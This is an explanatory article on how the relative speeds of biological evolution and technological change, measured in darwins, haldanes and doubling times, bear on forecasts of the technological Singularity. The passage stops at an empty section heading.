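# Relative acceleration of biological and technological change and why it matters for forecasting the Singularity

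## What is being compared, and why would it date the Singularity?

The technological Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that older models of the future fail. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea this form in 1993, and many people have since tried to predict when it will happen. They often compare how fast living things and technology change. Living things change over generations, while engineered technology, especially computing, changes within years. Forecasters treat the gap between these speeds, and how it widens, as evidence about when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive and whether it will run on neurons or chips. How much they can infer from the gap depends first on what they mean by "biological", because writers use the word for processes that have little in common.

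### Three kinds of biological change

Natural evolution is unplanned change in a population's inherited traits over generations. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and each round of trial takes at least one generation. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) compared the largest nervous systems known from each geological period with the memory of the large computers of each decade, to see how the rates of biological and technological development differ.

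The tools of biotechnology, such as machines that read DNA and methods for writing or editing it, are engineered products and can improve as other engineered products do. Comparing sequencing machines with computers therefore means comparing two industries. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a well-known example of such improvement. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. At a steady pace it would have taken ten thousand years, but if yearly output doubles every year, it takes a little over thirteen.

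Deliberate enhancement means making human beings more capable, for example by choosing among embryos according to genetic predictions of their traits. It relies on biotechnology such as sequencing machines, which may become twice as good within a year, but the people it produces still take about two decades to grow up.

These senses are easy to confuse. Computers have far outpaced natural evolution, but this doesn't mean genetic enhancement is hopelessly slow, because embryo selection doesn't depend on natural selection. A steep fall in the price of sequencing also doesn't show that enhanced adults are close.

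### Rates, acceleration and doubling times

A rate is change per unit of time, and acceleration is an increase in the rate. Suppose a computer at a fixed price does 100 units of work in year 0, and this figure doubles every two years. It reaches 200 in year 2, 400 in year 4 and 800 in year 6. The rate is 50 units a year over the first two years, then 100, then 200. Progress accelerates even though the underlying process, a doubling every two years, stays the same.

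Growth by a constant factor in equal times is exponential growth, and the time it takes to double is the doubling time, here two years. Scientists often prefer the e-folding time, in which a quantity grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.718. With doubling time *T* and e-folding time *τ*, the quantity at time *t* is

X(t) = X(0) · 2^(t/T) = X(0) · e^(t/τ), where τ = T / 0.693.

For the computer in the example, τ is about 2.9 years.

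A measure of biological capability might also start at 100 but double every twenty years. After twenty years it would stand at 200 and the computer at 102,400, which is 512 times as much. The ratio between them also grows exponentially, doubling about every 2.2 years, even though both doubling times stay constant. A gap that widens at an increasing pace is therefore not evidence that technology has entered a new regime, since two steady exponentials can produce it.

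A shrinking doubling time would be stronger evidence. Moravec reported that the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years before the 1980s, every eighteen months during them, and every year in the 1990s. This is faster than exponential growth. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the mathematics of such cases. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge *X*:

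X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

Here X′(t) is the rate of growth, *g* is a constant, and the exponent *φ* measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ equals 1, but if φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

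One can take such a model seriously without believing in infinite knowledge. Sandberg compares it with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities. In those theories, the infinity marks the limit of the theory, and in a growth model it probably marks a date near which factors outside the model start to determine what happens. The technological Singularity takes its name from this mathematics, but a very large, finite speed-up would be enough to produce one.

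### What forecasters mean by the Singularity

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "Singularity" in the literature, some of them hard to reconcile. One is unending acceleration, and another is the moment when change stops accelerating and starts to slow down. The three main groups of meanings are accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails.

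The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) noted that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty in building an intelligent machine lies in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could build that machine could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good wrote that science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

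Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) put the argument in the form that most writers now quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would use. His definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but it leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which is the question that the exponent φ stands for.

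Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treats superhuman intelligence, whatever form it takes, as the essence of the Singularity. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

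Kurzweil defines the Singularity more loosely in *The Six Epochs*, as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their technology in the process, so the line between biological and engineered intelligence would disappear.

These views are harder to combine than popular accounts suggest. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these views support one another but the bold versions conflict. If technology follows smooth curves that can be extended to the end of the century, then superhuman minds have neither made the future unpredictable nor made the curve steeper. A forecaster who extends the trend in computing past the arrival of such minds implicitly assumes that they will not change it.

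Whether there is anything left to forecast also depends on how the Singularity is defined. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, quotes Vinge but defines the event as AI drastically speeding up scientific and technical progress until people find it hard to keep up. AI could meet either definition before any system surpassed people in every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires.

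### Vinge's argument from speed

Vinge's essay makes the comparison with biology most explicitly. Animals can adapt to problems, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Natural selection has no model of the world, so it can test a variant only by having it live or die in the real world. People can simulate outcomes in their heads and discard most bad ideas without acting on them. Vinge estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran such simulations much faster would open a similar gap between itself and us.

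Vinge presented this as the best analogy he could find, and "thousands of times" is an illustration rather than a measurement. The analogy explains why a change in the method of solving problems could produce a jump in speed that no earlier trend would have revealed. It works best where simulated trials can replace real ones. A chess player or a programmer can do nearly everything by simulation, but someone studying how a drug affects ageing in people has to wait for people to age, unless the simulation is good enough to trust.

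He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

All of Vinge's routes except the biological one depend in large part on better computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Largely on that basis, he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has yet to close. Biology therefore had almost no effect on his estimate, although he included it as a route. When he annotated the essay ten years later, in the version reprinted as Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he added that the biological route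 also depends on hardware, although indirectly.

Vinge also thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His examples are mostly computer projects, such as teams of people and machines at chess tournaments, better decision-support systems, and the Internet as a joint tool, though advocates of genetic enhancement could cite his general argument. His closest proposal to altering the brain's biology is giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

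### How the comparison enters a forecast

One way to use the comparison is to plot biological and technological milestones on the same graph, find that the intervals between them shrink, and extend the curve. This requires biology and technology to be stages of a single process, as Kurzweil holds in his "law of accelerating returns". The method would work less well if one process replaced another. In an earlier essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec suggested that much faster cultural and technological evolution might completely replace evolution based on DNA. The speed of a process is a poor guide to the speed of its replacement. Sandberg argues more generally that historical data of this kind can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because the explosion depends on a feedback that has not operated before.

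Biology can also serve as a benchmark for machines. Moravec began with the retina, which processes a million regions of an image about ten times a second. Each comparable detection in robot vision takes a few hundred computer instructions, so matching the retina takes more than 1,000 million instructions per second. He scaled this up by mass to estimate about 100 million million instructions per second for the whole brain, a step he called a "risky extrapolation". Personal computers in 1999 were a million times slower, a gap of twenty doublings. Closing it would take twenty years if speed doubled every year, or thirty if it doubled every eighteen months.

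Exponential growth makes this method tolerant of error. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, those views imply waits of about 15 and 50 years, so a ten-millionfold disagreement moves the date by 35 years. These estimates cover only the hardware, however. Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so that intelligent machines would appear only after hardware had gone well past the brain.

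Moravec uses the same yardstick to measure speed. The memory of large computers grew about as much per decade as the neuron count of the largest nervous systems had grown per hundred million years, so engineers seemed to be "re-evolving mind" ten million times faster than evolution had. He says that matching bits to neurons is arbitrary, but sliding one scale along the other does not change the slope. Choosing to measure something other than memory and neuron counts could change it.

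The comparison's remaining use is to rank the routes by speed and ask which will reach the Singularity first. Forecasters now also rank routes within AI. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* orders the feedback loops of AI progress by their delays, from software, where each cycle requires training a new model, to chip production, where it requires building a factory. A cycle of human enhancement would be much slower than the software loop because it includes a childhood.

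However, the faster-improving route may not reach the Singularity first, because it may need to improve more. In the earlier example, the computer would take forty years to improve a millionfold. If the biological quantity only needs to double, it would take twenty years and get there first, despite growing ten times more slowly. Vinge's remark that the hardest problems are already solved in human beings implies that the biological route needs less improvement.

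The routes may also depend on one another. In Good's view, machine intelligence probably had no ceiling below the level of human genius. If it did, the main hope of an intelligence explosion would lie with "specially bred men and women", though he allowed that they might remove the ceiling once they worked on the problem.

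## Does technology change faster than living things evolve?

Moravec's ratio of ten million to one applies only to computer memory and neuron counts. Biologists have a more general measure of how fast a trait changes, and archaeologists have applied it to stone points, pots and houses. By that measure, technology changes faster than animals evolve, but the typical gap is less than tenfold even over a thousand years, and its size depends on the time between measurements.

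### Darwins and haldanes

The darwin expresses change as a proportion. If x₁ is the average value of a trait at the start, x₂ the average at the end, and Δt the time between them in millions of years, then

rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / Δt

where ln is the natural logarithm. A trait that grows by a factor of *e* in a million years changes at one darwin. Suppose the average beak in a population of birds deepens from 10 to 11 millimetres in ten years. The logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.095, and ten years is 0.00001 of a million years, so the rate is about 9,500 darwins. Numbers this large are normal over short periods. They don't imply that the beak will go on growing for a million years.

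Because the formula uses a ratio, the units cancel, and a researcher can compare how fast a beak and an arrowhead change. But the comparison is fair only between quantities of the same kind. If an animal keeps its shape and grows 10% longer, its volume grows by 33%, so its rate in darwins is three times as high for volume as for length. The darwin also does not account for variation among individuals, which matters in biology because natural selection acts on it.

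The haldane takes them into account by measuring change in standard deviations per generation:

rate in haldanes = (x₂ − x₁) / (s · g)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the trait within the population and *g* is the number of generations. If the birds' beaks have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and a generation lasts five years, the population has moved one standard deviation in two generations, a rate of 0.5 haldanes. If the standard deviation were 2 millimetres, the same growth would be 0.25 haldanes. This unit suits the study of selection but is awkward for artefacts such as arrowheads, because researchers have to decide how long a generation lasts.

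### Perreault's comparison of artefacts and animals

The anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, chose darwins for that reason, and because archaeologists often don't report the standard deviations that haldanes require. He collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, mostly from North America. They describe simple dimensions, such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pottery, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out laboratory populations and populations that people had disturbed.

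The artefacts changed faster than the animals on average, at 4,709 darwins against 3,187, but the two ranges overlap almost entirely. The animal rates run from 0.003 to about 298,000 darwins and the artefact rates from 7 to about 615,000. The averages are also misleading, because rates come out higher when researchers measure them over shorter periods. A set of rates with more short intervals would look faster for that reason alone. Biologists already knew of this interval effect in animals, and Perreault found it in artefacts too.

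To remove this distortion, Perreault fitted a line relating the logarithm of the rate to the logarithm of the interval, with a different line for artefacts and for animals. He used a mixed model, which also allows each series of measurements to have its own general level, so that a site with dozens of rates doesn't dominate the result. With the interval in millions of years, his coefficients give these lines:

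artefacts: ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 · ln(Δt)

animals: ln(rate) = −1.38 − 0.793 · ln(Δt)

Reading both lines at the same interval gives a fair comparison. The table shows the typical rates and the total change each implies. Perreault reports the rates for one year and 1,000 years, and the 50-year rates follow from his fit.

| Interval | Artefacts | Animals | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 1.5 |
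| 50 years | about 2,100 darwins (11%) | about 660 darwins (3.4%) | 3.2 |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42%) | 61 darwins (6%) | 5.7 |

The gap grows with the interval because the animals' line falls more steeply. The slopes differ by 0.194, so the ratio of the artefact rate to the animal rate is roughly 1.5 × t^0.194, where t is the interval in years. Each tenfold increase in the interval multiplies this ratio by about 1.56. The lines cross at an interval of about six weeks, over which both artefacts and animals typically change by about 1%.

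Perreault describes cultural change as accumulating at an increasingly faster pace than biological change. His slopes imply that both slow down over longer intervals, but cultural change slows down less. The total change, measured as a logarithm, is the rate multiplied by the interval, and it grows as the interval to the power 0.40 for artefacts and 0.21 for animals. Over an interval ten times as long, artefacts therefore change about 2.5 times as much and animals about 1.6 times as much.

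In one of two checks, he removed the fossil rates, which cover very long intervals and might have affected the slope of the animals' line. This left 283 animal rates and increased the difference between the slopes to 0.28. With those coefficients, artefacts and animals change at nearly the same rate over one year, but artefacts change almost eight times faster over a thousand years.

Perreault's other check was to recalculate the rates as change per generation, since a short-lived animal may reproduce several times in a year and so evolve a good deal. For the artefacts, he counted twenty years as one generation, which is about the length of a human one. He found that culture was faster at every interval, including those shorter than a human generation. The size of the gap is hard to recover, because the published table lists an interaction of −0.026 with a standard error of 0.15 as highly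 significant, which can't be right. It is easier to believe that culture was faster, since people in his sample changed their tools within periods too short for human genetic evolution to have begun.

### Songs, novels and cars

In January 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published what looked like the opposite result in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Most of the cultural traits they measured changed about as fast as traits in wild animals. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists their four cultural "populations" as 17,094 songs from the American charts of 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*. The team used computers to measure many traits in each, such as loud guitars in songs, the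 power of car engines, and how often novelists wrote about the English aristocracy. They compared the rates of change with those in famous long-term studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

Lambert's team attributed the slowness to forces that hold a trait near its current value. Leroi's explanation is that audiences like what they know, and producers give it to them. Guitar rock may become scarce, sound fresh again, return to the charts and then lose its appeal, but musicians never forget how to make it. The charts change a lot within two years, but much of this short-term change cancelled out between 1960 and 2010.

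Part of the disagreement with Perreault comes from the choice of animals. Biologists had followed these populations because they hoped to watch evolution happen, so the animals evolve at close to the fastest possible rate. Perreault's set includes many animals that evolve more slowly. He also used a different kind of artefact, and the width of a stone point need not change at a similar rate to the frequency of a theme in novels.

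The units differ as well. As Cosmos' *Modern culture isn't evolving that quickly* reports, Lambert's team used haldanes to account for variation within each population. Songs and cars on sale in the same year can differ enormously, which makes a given change look smaller in haldanes. For example, if the average car engine goes from 100 to 150 horsepower in 25 years, with a standard deviation of 50 horsepower, it has moved one standard deviation. A species that breeds yearly has moved just as far if its average length increases by 5% in the same time, with a standard deviation of 5%. If a generation of cars also lasts a year, both score 0.04 haldanes, but in darwins the engine changes about eight times as fast as the animal. Both figures are correct, because haldanes measure change relative to the variation already present, while darwins measure proportional change in the trait itself.

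Perreault raised a different objection to the study in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020). The animals in it had generations of about one year. He thought human culture should be compared with the biological evolution of a species that reproduces as slowly as we do, and that if culture evolves as fast as moths, it evolves far faster than human biology. Leroi replied that the "offspring" of a song are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write, produce and release, so an animal with yearly generations is a reasonable match. But he agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects evolve faster than human biology. That agreement matters more than the dispute when comparing the speed of technology with the speed of human evolution.

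Even within popular music, the answer depends on what is measured. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, tracked the harmony and timbre of about 17,000 American chart recordings and found continuous change with some particularly rapid periods. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the movement of albums through the charts had clearly accelerated. Number-one albums once took more than a month to reach the top, but now an album either enters the chart at number one or never gets there. Over three decades, the number of albums reaching the top rose from about a dozen a year to about 40. Turnover can accelerate while the music changes slowly, because a new album may sound much like the one it replaces.

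The pace of change also depends on the unit of time. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) argues that cultural change depends on the number of interactions between people, so researchers should measure time in interactions rather than years. Interactions per year have increased as populations have grown, so modern change would look much slower measured this way. This helps explain why change is fast, but forecasting when an event will happen still requires an estimate in years.

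### Why short intervals give high rates

The interval effect influences every comparison of old and recent change, so it matters whether the effect reflects something that happens in nature. Perreault gives two reasons why it might. First, traits often reverse direction. If a beak deepens for five years and then returns to its old size over the next five, the rate measured over either half is high, but the rate over the whole decade is zero. Second, traits tend to stop changing once they suit their function. The interval can then keep growing while the total change stays roughly constant, so the calculated rate falls.

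The arithmetic alone produces much of this pattern. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, point out that a graph of rates against time plots a ratio against its own denominator. If the amount of change grows as the interval to the power *b*, the rate grows as the interval to the power *b* − 1, and this gives three useful reference points:

- Steady change in one direction has *b* = 1, so the slope on a logarithmic graph is 0.
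- Random drift has *b* = 1/2, so the slope is −1/2, even though the process never slows down.
- Change that is unrelated to the interval has *b* = 0, so the slope is −1.

The line would rise only if the total amount of change accelerated, which De Lisle and Svensson think is unlikely to last long in evolution. They therefore expect the line to fall almost everywhere and learn little when it does.

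De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six published sets of evolutionary rates. In the largest, with 5,392 records of vertebrate body size, the slope of rate against time interval on log scales was −1.02, which means that longer intervals brought no more change than shorter ones. The amount of change began to increase with time only beyond about 72,000 years. The same pattern appeared in changes within a single generation (mainly in fish), which evolution between generations can't explain. Across the six sets, differences in the spread of time intervals explained 99.5% of the variation in the strength of the pattern, but only 39% when the body-size data were excluded. De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting the amount of change, rather than the rate, against time.

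*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) emphasises errors in the numerator, the measured change. A small sample may misrepresent its population, and a soft-bodied animal is hard to measure. Such errors don't grow with the time between specimens, but the calculation divides them by that time. If a trait hasn't changed but two samples differ by 2% through error, the apparent rate is almost 20,000 darwins when the samples are a year apart and about 20 when they are a thousand years apart.

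O'Meara and Beaulieu tested this by randomly shuffling the observed amounts of change among the observed time intervals and recalculating the rates, which destroys any real connection between change and time. In a set of 5,886 body-size rates, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in those data, while curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% of it on average. The difference is statistically significant but has little practical importance. Real change became visible mainly over the longest intervals, where it was large enough to exceed the noise. They got similar results with a historically important collection of rates by the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich, which Perreault had also drawn on.

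Gaps in the fossil record can also distort measured rates. Reijenga and Close (2025), in *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, studied how often new genera appear and disappear within larger groups of marine animals, rather than how fast traits change. With the usual method, short-lived groups seemed to have much higher rates than long-lived ones. With a method that corrects for gaps in the fossil record, the relationship almost vanished for the origin of genera and was no longer significant for extinction. In a simulation where the true rates were constant, the usual method produced the false pattern when each species had only a 50% chance of leaving a fossil in each period, but not when the fossil record was complete. Reijenga and Close conclude that plotting a ratio against its denominator doesn't always explain such patterns, and that the cause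 may differ between datasets.

These explanations can all be true at once. The Galápagos finches visibly change with the weather, so reversals and stasis do happen, and sampling and measurement errors add to their effect.

### What survives of Perreault's result

Dividing by time can't explain why artefacts change faster than animals over the same interval. Both rates have the same denominator, so their ratio is the ratio of the amounts of change. In a thousand years, a typical artefact changes by 42% and a typical animal by 6%. Perreault's main comparison is therefore much safer than the interval effect.

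Errors don't cancel in the same way, because they may be larger for one group than for the other. Over one year, Perreault's typical changes are 2.2% for artefacts and 1.5% for animals. If archaeologists work with smaller or more mixed samples than biologists do, noise could easily produce a difference that small. Noise is less likely to explain the gap at a thousand years, since errors would have to reach tens of per cent to produce it. The slope for artefacts also suggests that they really changed, because it is −0.599, with a standard error of 0.01, and would be close to −1 if the measurements were all noise. The slope doesn't identify the process behind the change, because it is close to the value for random drift, but selection with a moving target can produce much the same figure.

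The animals' slope is less certain. Perreault's value of −0.793 implies that animal change slowly accumulates, whereas De Lisle and Svensson found almost no accumulated change in body size over tens of thousands of years. If their larger dataset is the better guide, culture's advantage would grow faster with time than the power 0.194 suggests. But none of the critics' datasets includes artefacts, so we can't tell from them how much of the measured change in artefacts is error.

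Claims about acceleration are less well supported. Perreault found that older artefacts have lower rates of change, but he concluded that the interval effect explains at least part of this apparent acceleration. Objects decay and sites disappear, so archaeologists usually have to measure older change over longer intervals, which makes it look slower. The same bias can affect any timeline that records recent events in more detail than early ones, including the lists of milestones that some forecasters use.

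As a remedy, O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend using intervals of equal length throughout. They cite a study of bird extinctions that averaged the rate over successive 100-year windows and found, contrary to expectation, that the present rate was not the highest. A record of computing power meets this standard if it compares each decade with the next, but not if it compares a century of mechanical calculators with the last five years of chips.

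### Computers on the same scale

Neither Perreault nor Lambert's team included computers, the technology most people would think of first. Leroi told Inside Science that computers almost certainly evolve much faster than living things. If performance doubles every two years, a simple calculation (not from either study) gives a rate of ln(2) divided by 0.000002, or about 347,000 darwins. On Perreault's fit, a typical artefact measured over 50 years changes at about 2,100 darwins, so computers would change about 165 times as fast as a typical artefact and over 500 times as fast as a typical animal.

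The ratio depends on the interval here too, because steady exponential growth has the same rate over any interval, while the rates for artefacts and animals fall as the interval lengthens. Over one year, the computer changes only 16 times as fast as the artefact. Perreault's highest single rate, 614,969 darwins for the length of iron and steel points in Saskatchewan, even exceeds the computer's. But that rate could not last, because after 50 years a point would be more than twenty trillion times its original length. The computer differs mainly in that its performance keeps growing, and after the same 50 years it really would be 33 million times its original level.

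This makes the comparison less fair than it looks. Designers want as much performance as they can get, so each improvement adds to the last. But a spear point has a best width, which depends on the shaft, the prey and the strength of the stone, and once makers have found it they have good reason to stay near it. The same is true of some parts of a computer. A keyboard's width has to suit human hands, and its rate of change over the past 50 years would be very different from that of processor speed.

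A fairer counterpart to computing performance would be how well hunters can kill an animal at a distance. Measuring this would mean following the task from the spear to the bow to the gun. Perreault's method instead tracks a dimension within a continuing type of object, so a series of spear points ends when people take up another weapon. His data therefore leave out many of the largest technological advances. A performance index has the opposite bias because it counts every change of method as progress along the same curve, and people tend to build such indices for technologies that are improving quickly.

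The numbers also depend on how one defines performance. Squaring a performance index doubles its rate in darwins, even though the machines are the same. Perreault said it was unclear whether his findings could be compared with the performance of modern information technology, or extended to social norms and institutions. The factor of 165 therefore reasonably illustrates how unusual computing is, but it does not measure how much faster technology in general changes than biology.

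### Has human evolution sped up?

People have continued to evolve since they began to make tools, and geneticists have evidence that human evolution has accelerated. The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued this in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), after finding many long, unbroken stretches of DNA that are common among living people. Each generation reshuffles the genome, so a long stretch must be young, and a young stretch that is already common has probably spread because it helped its carriers survive or reproduce.

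A high count of recent cases doesn't by itself prove that selection accelerated, because older stretches have broken up and are harder to detect. Hawks's team therefore worked out what the genome would look like if selection had always been as common as it recently seems to have been. People would have at most a tenth of their actual genetic variation, because each successful variant removes some of the variation around it. There would also be implausibly many differences between humans and chimpanzees, and almost 100 times as many common long stretches as the team observed. They concluded that selection had accelerated greatly in the past 40,000 years. *Genome study places modern humans in the evolutionary fast lane* (Mattmiller, 2007), a University of Wisconsin–Madison announcement, reports their estimate that selection in the past 5,000 years was roughly 100 times as fast as in any other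 period of human evolution.

They propose two causes. First, a larger population produces more mutations, including more useful ones, and the number of people has grown from a few million 10,000 years ago to billions. Second, farming and village life gave people new foods and exposed them to new epidemics, which made previously useless variants valuable. The best-known of these variants lets adults digest milk, and it spread only where people kept dairy animals.

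Ancient DNA provides a more direct test because it shows how common a gene variant was at different dates. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues published the largest such study in April 2026. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, they analysed 15,836 ancient genomes from Europe and parts of the Middle East, along with 6,438 modern ones. Earlier work on ancient DNA had found about 21 cases of directional selection, in which one version of a gene steadily becomes more common. Akbari's team found 479, and selection sped up after the introduction of farming.

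In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks welcomes this as confirmation of the 2007 model, in which he has a stake. The agreement is impressive because the methods have different weaknesses. The 2007 method could detect only new mutations under strong selection, while ancient DNA also reveals small shifts in long-standing variants. Hawks's team had estimated that selection affected about one gene in seven. Akbari's team projects at least 3,800 separate signals, which Hawks takes to correspond to roughly one gene in six. The same group has also found 40 selected variants in a much smaller sample of about 1,800 genomes from eastern Eurasia. Good evidence from Africa will take longer, because DNA survives poorly in warm climates. Akbari's model assumes that selection on each variant stayed equally strong over time, so it probably misses cases where the pressure changed.

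Some of the variants that became more common are associated today with higher intelligence test scores and more years of schooling. Akbari's team warns against concluding that Europeans evolved to be smarter. Schools didn't exist in the Stone Age, so the variants must have spread for some other reason, and many genes affect several traits. Hawks adds that a score built from the DNA of living people may not work for an ancient population, whose variants occurred in different combinations.

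These findings can't be converted into darwins, because geneticists count the variants under selection or measure how quickly they spread, whereas a darwin measures how quickly a trait changes in size. A hundredfold increase in selection therefore doesn't mean that human bodies or brains change 100 times as fast. Akbari's team also attributes only about 2% of the shifts in gene frequency to directional selection, and the rest to causes such as migration, the mixing of populations and chance.

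Even at its accelerated pace, evolution is very slow compared with technological change. Mattmiller cites a variant of the gene CCR5 that appeared about 4,000 years ago and may have spread because it protected people from smallpox. About 10% of Europeans now carry it. A forecaster who expects the Singularity within this century allows for at most three or four more human generations, too few for natural selection to alter the outcome.

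## Is there one accelerating curve from the first cells to the computer?

Some forecasters use the history of life as evidence about when the Singularity will come. They treat life and technology as stages of one process that has been speeding up for billions of years, and they expect the next stage to follow the same trend. The view is best known from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

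### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil's argument starts from feedback. An evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. For example, DNA gave life a digital record of what had worked, and once animal body plans were settled, organs such as the brain could evolve faster. A process also attracts more resources as it becomes more effective, so the exponential growth rate itself increases. Each method, or "paradigm", eventually exhausts its potential and is replaced by a new one.

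Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, begun by a species that could reason and had thumbs. By his account, the first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. Major shifts took tens of millions of years during the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, and *Homo sapiens* evolved in hundreds of thousands of years. The pace then became "too fast for evolution through DNA-guided protein synthesis", and the acceleration continued in technology. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, a paradigm shift around AD 1000 took a century or two, and by 2001 one took a few years.

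A single curve from the first cells to the computer joins two processes with different mechanisms. DNA-based evolution had not reached its maximum speed when technological change began alongside it. It continued, and in people it even accelerated. To show that the two processes form one curve, a forecaster needs a quantity that both change, measured in the same way before and after the curve switches from one to the other.

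Kurzweil's own measurements come mostly from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain this he assumes that computing power is proportional to *W*, the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use. With constant spending, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, at a rate *n*, then

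W′(t) = k · e^(nt) · W(t), so W(t) = W(0) · exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

where *k* is a constant. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil prints a different solution, of the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²) and grows more slowly. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential and so does the curve he fitted to the machines. On that curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. It goes on shrinking without ever reaching zero, so computing power stays finite at every date. Kurzweil accepts this, since his Singularity requires only very rapid change.

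Kurzweil's model assumes, however, that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, regardless of how much people already know. In Sandberg's growth equation, this corresponds to setting the exponent φ to 1 and attributing the rest of the acceleration to rising spending.

### The arithmetic of 20,000 years

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He derives it from the claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles roughly every decade. If the rate starts at one year of progress per calendar year and doubles smoothly, the century's total is

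∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) · (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

One can also go decade by decade and count each at the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Kurzweil's figure matches the second method. So does his remark that people will see a century of progress in 25 calendar years. That method counts 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third, which add up to 100. With smooth growth, a century of progress would take about 30 calendar years. Kurzweil also thinks the doubling time is getting shorter, which would raise the smooth total above 14,800.

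The choice of method matters little, because at the pace of 2100 the missing 5,700 years of progress would take less than six calendar years. A bigger difficulty is that Kurzweil doesn't define a "year of progress" independently of the doubling, so the calculation restates his assumption in a more striking form. Someone who thinks life changed more between 1900 and 1920 than between 1980 and 2000 would reject both the doubling and the figure of 20,000 years that depends on it.

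### What other curves measure

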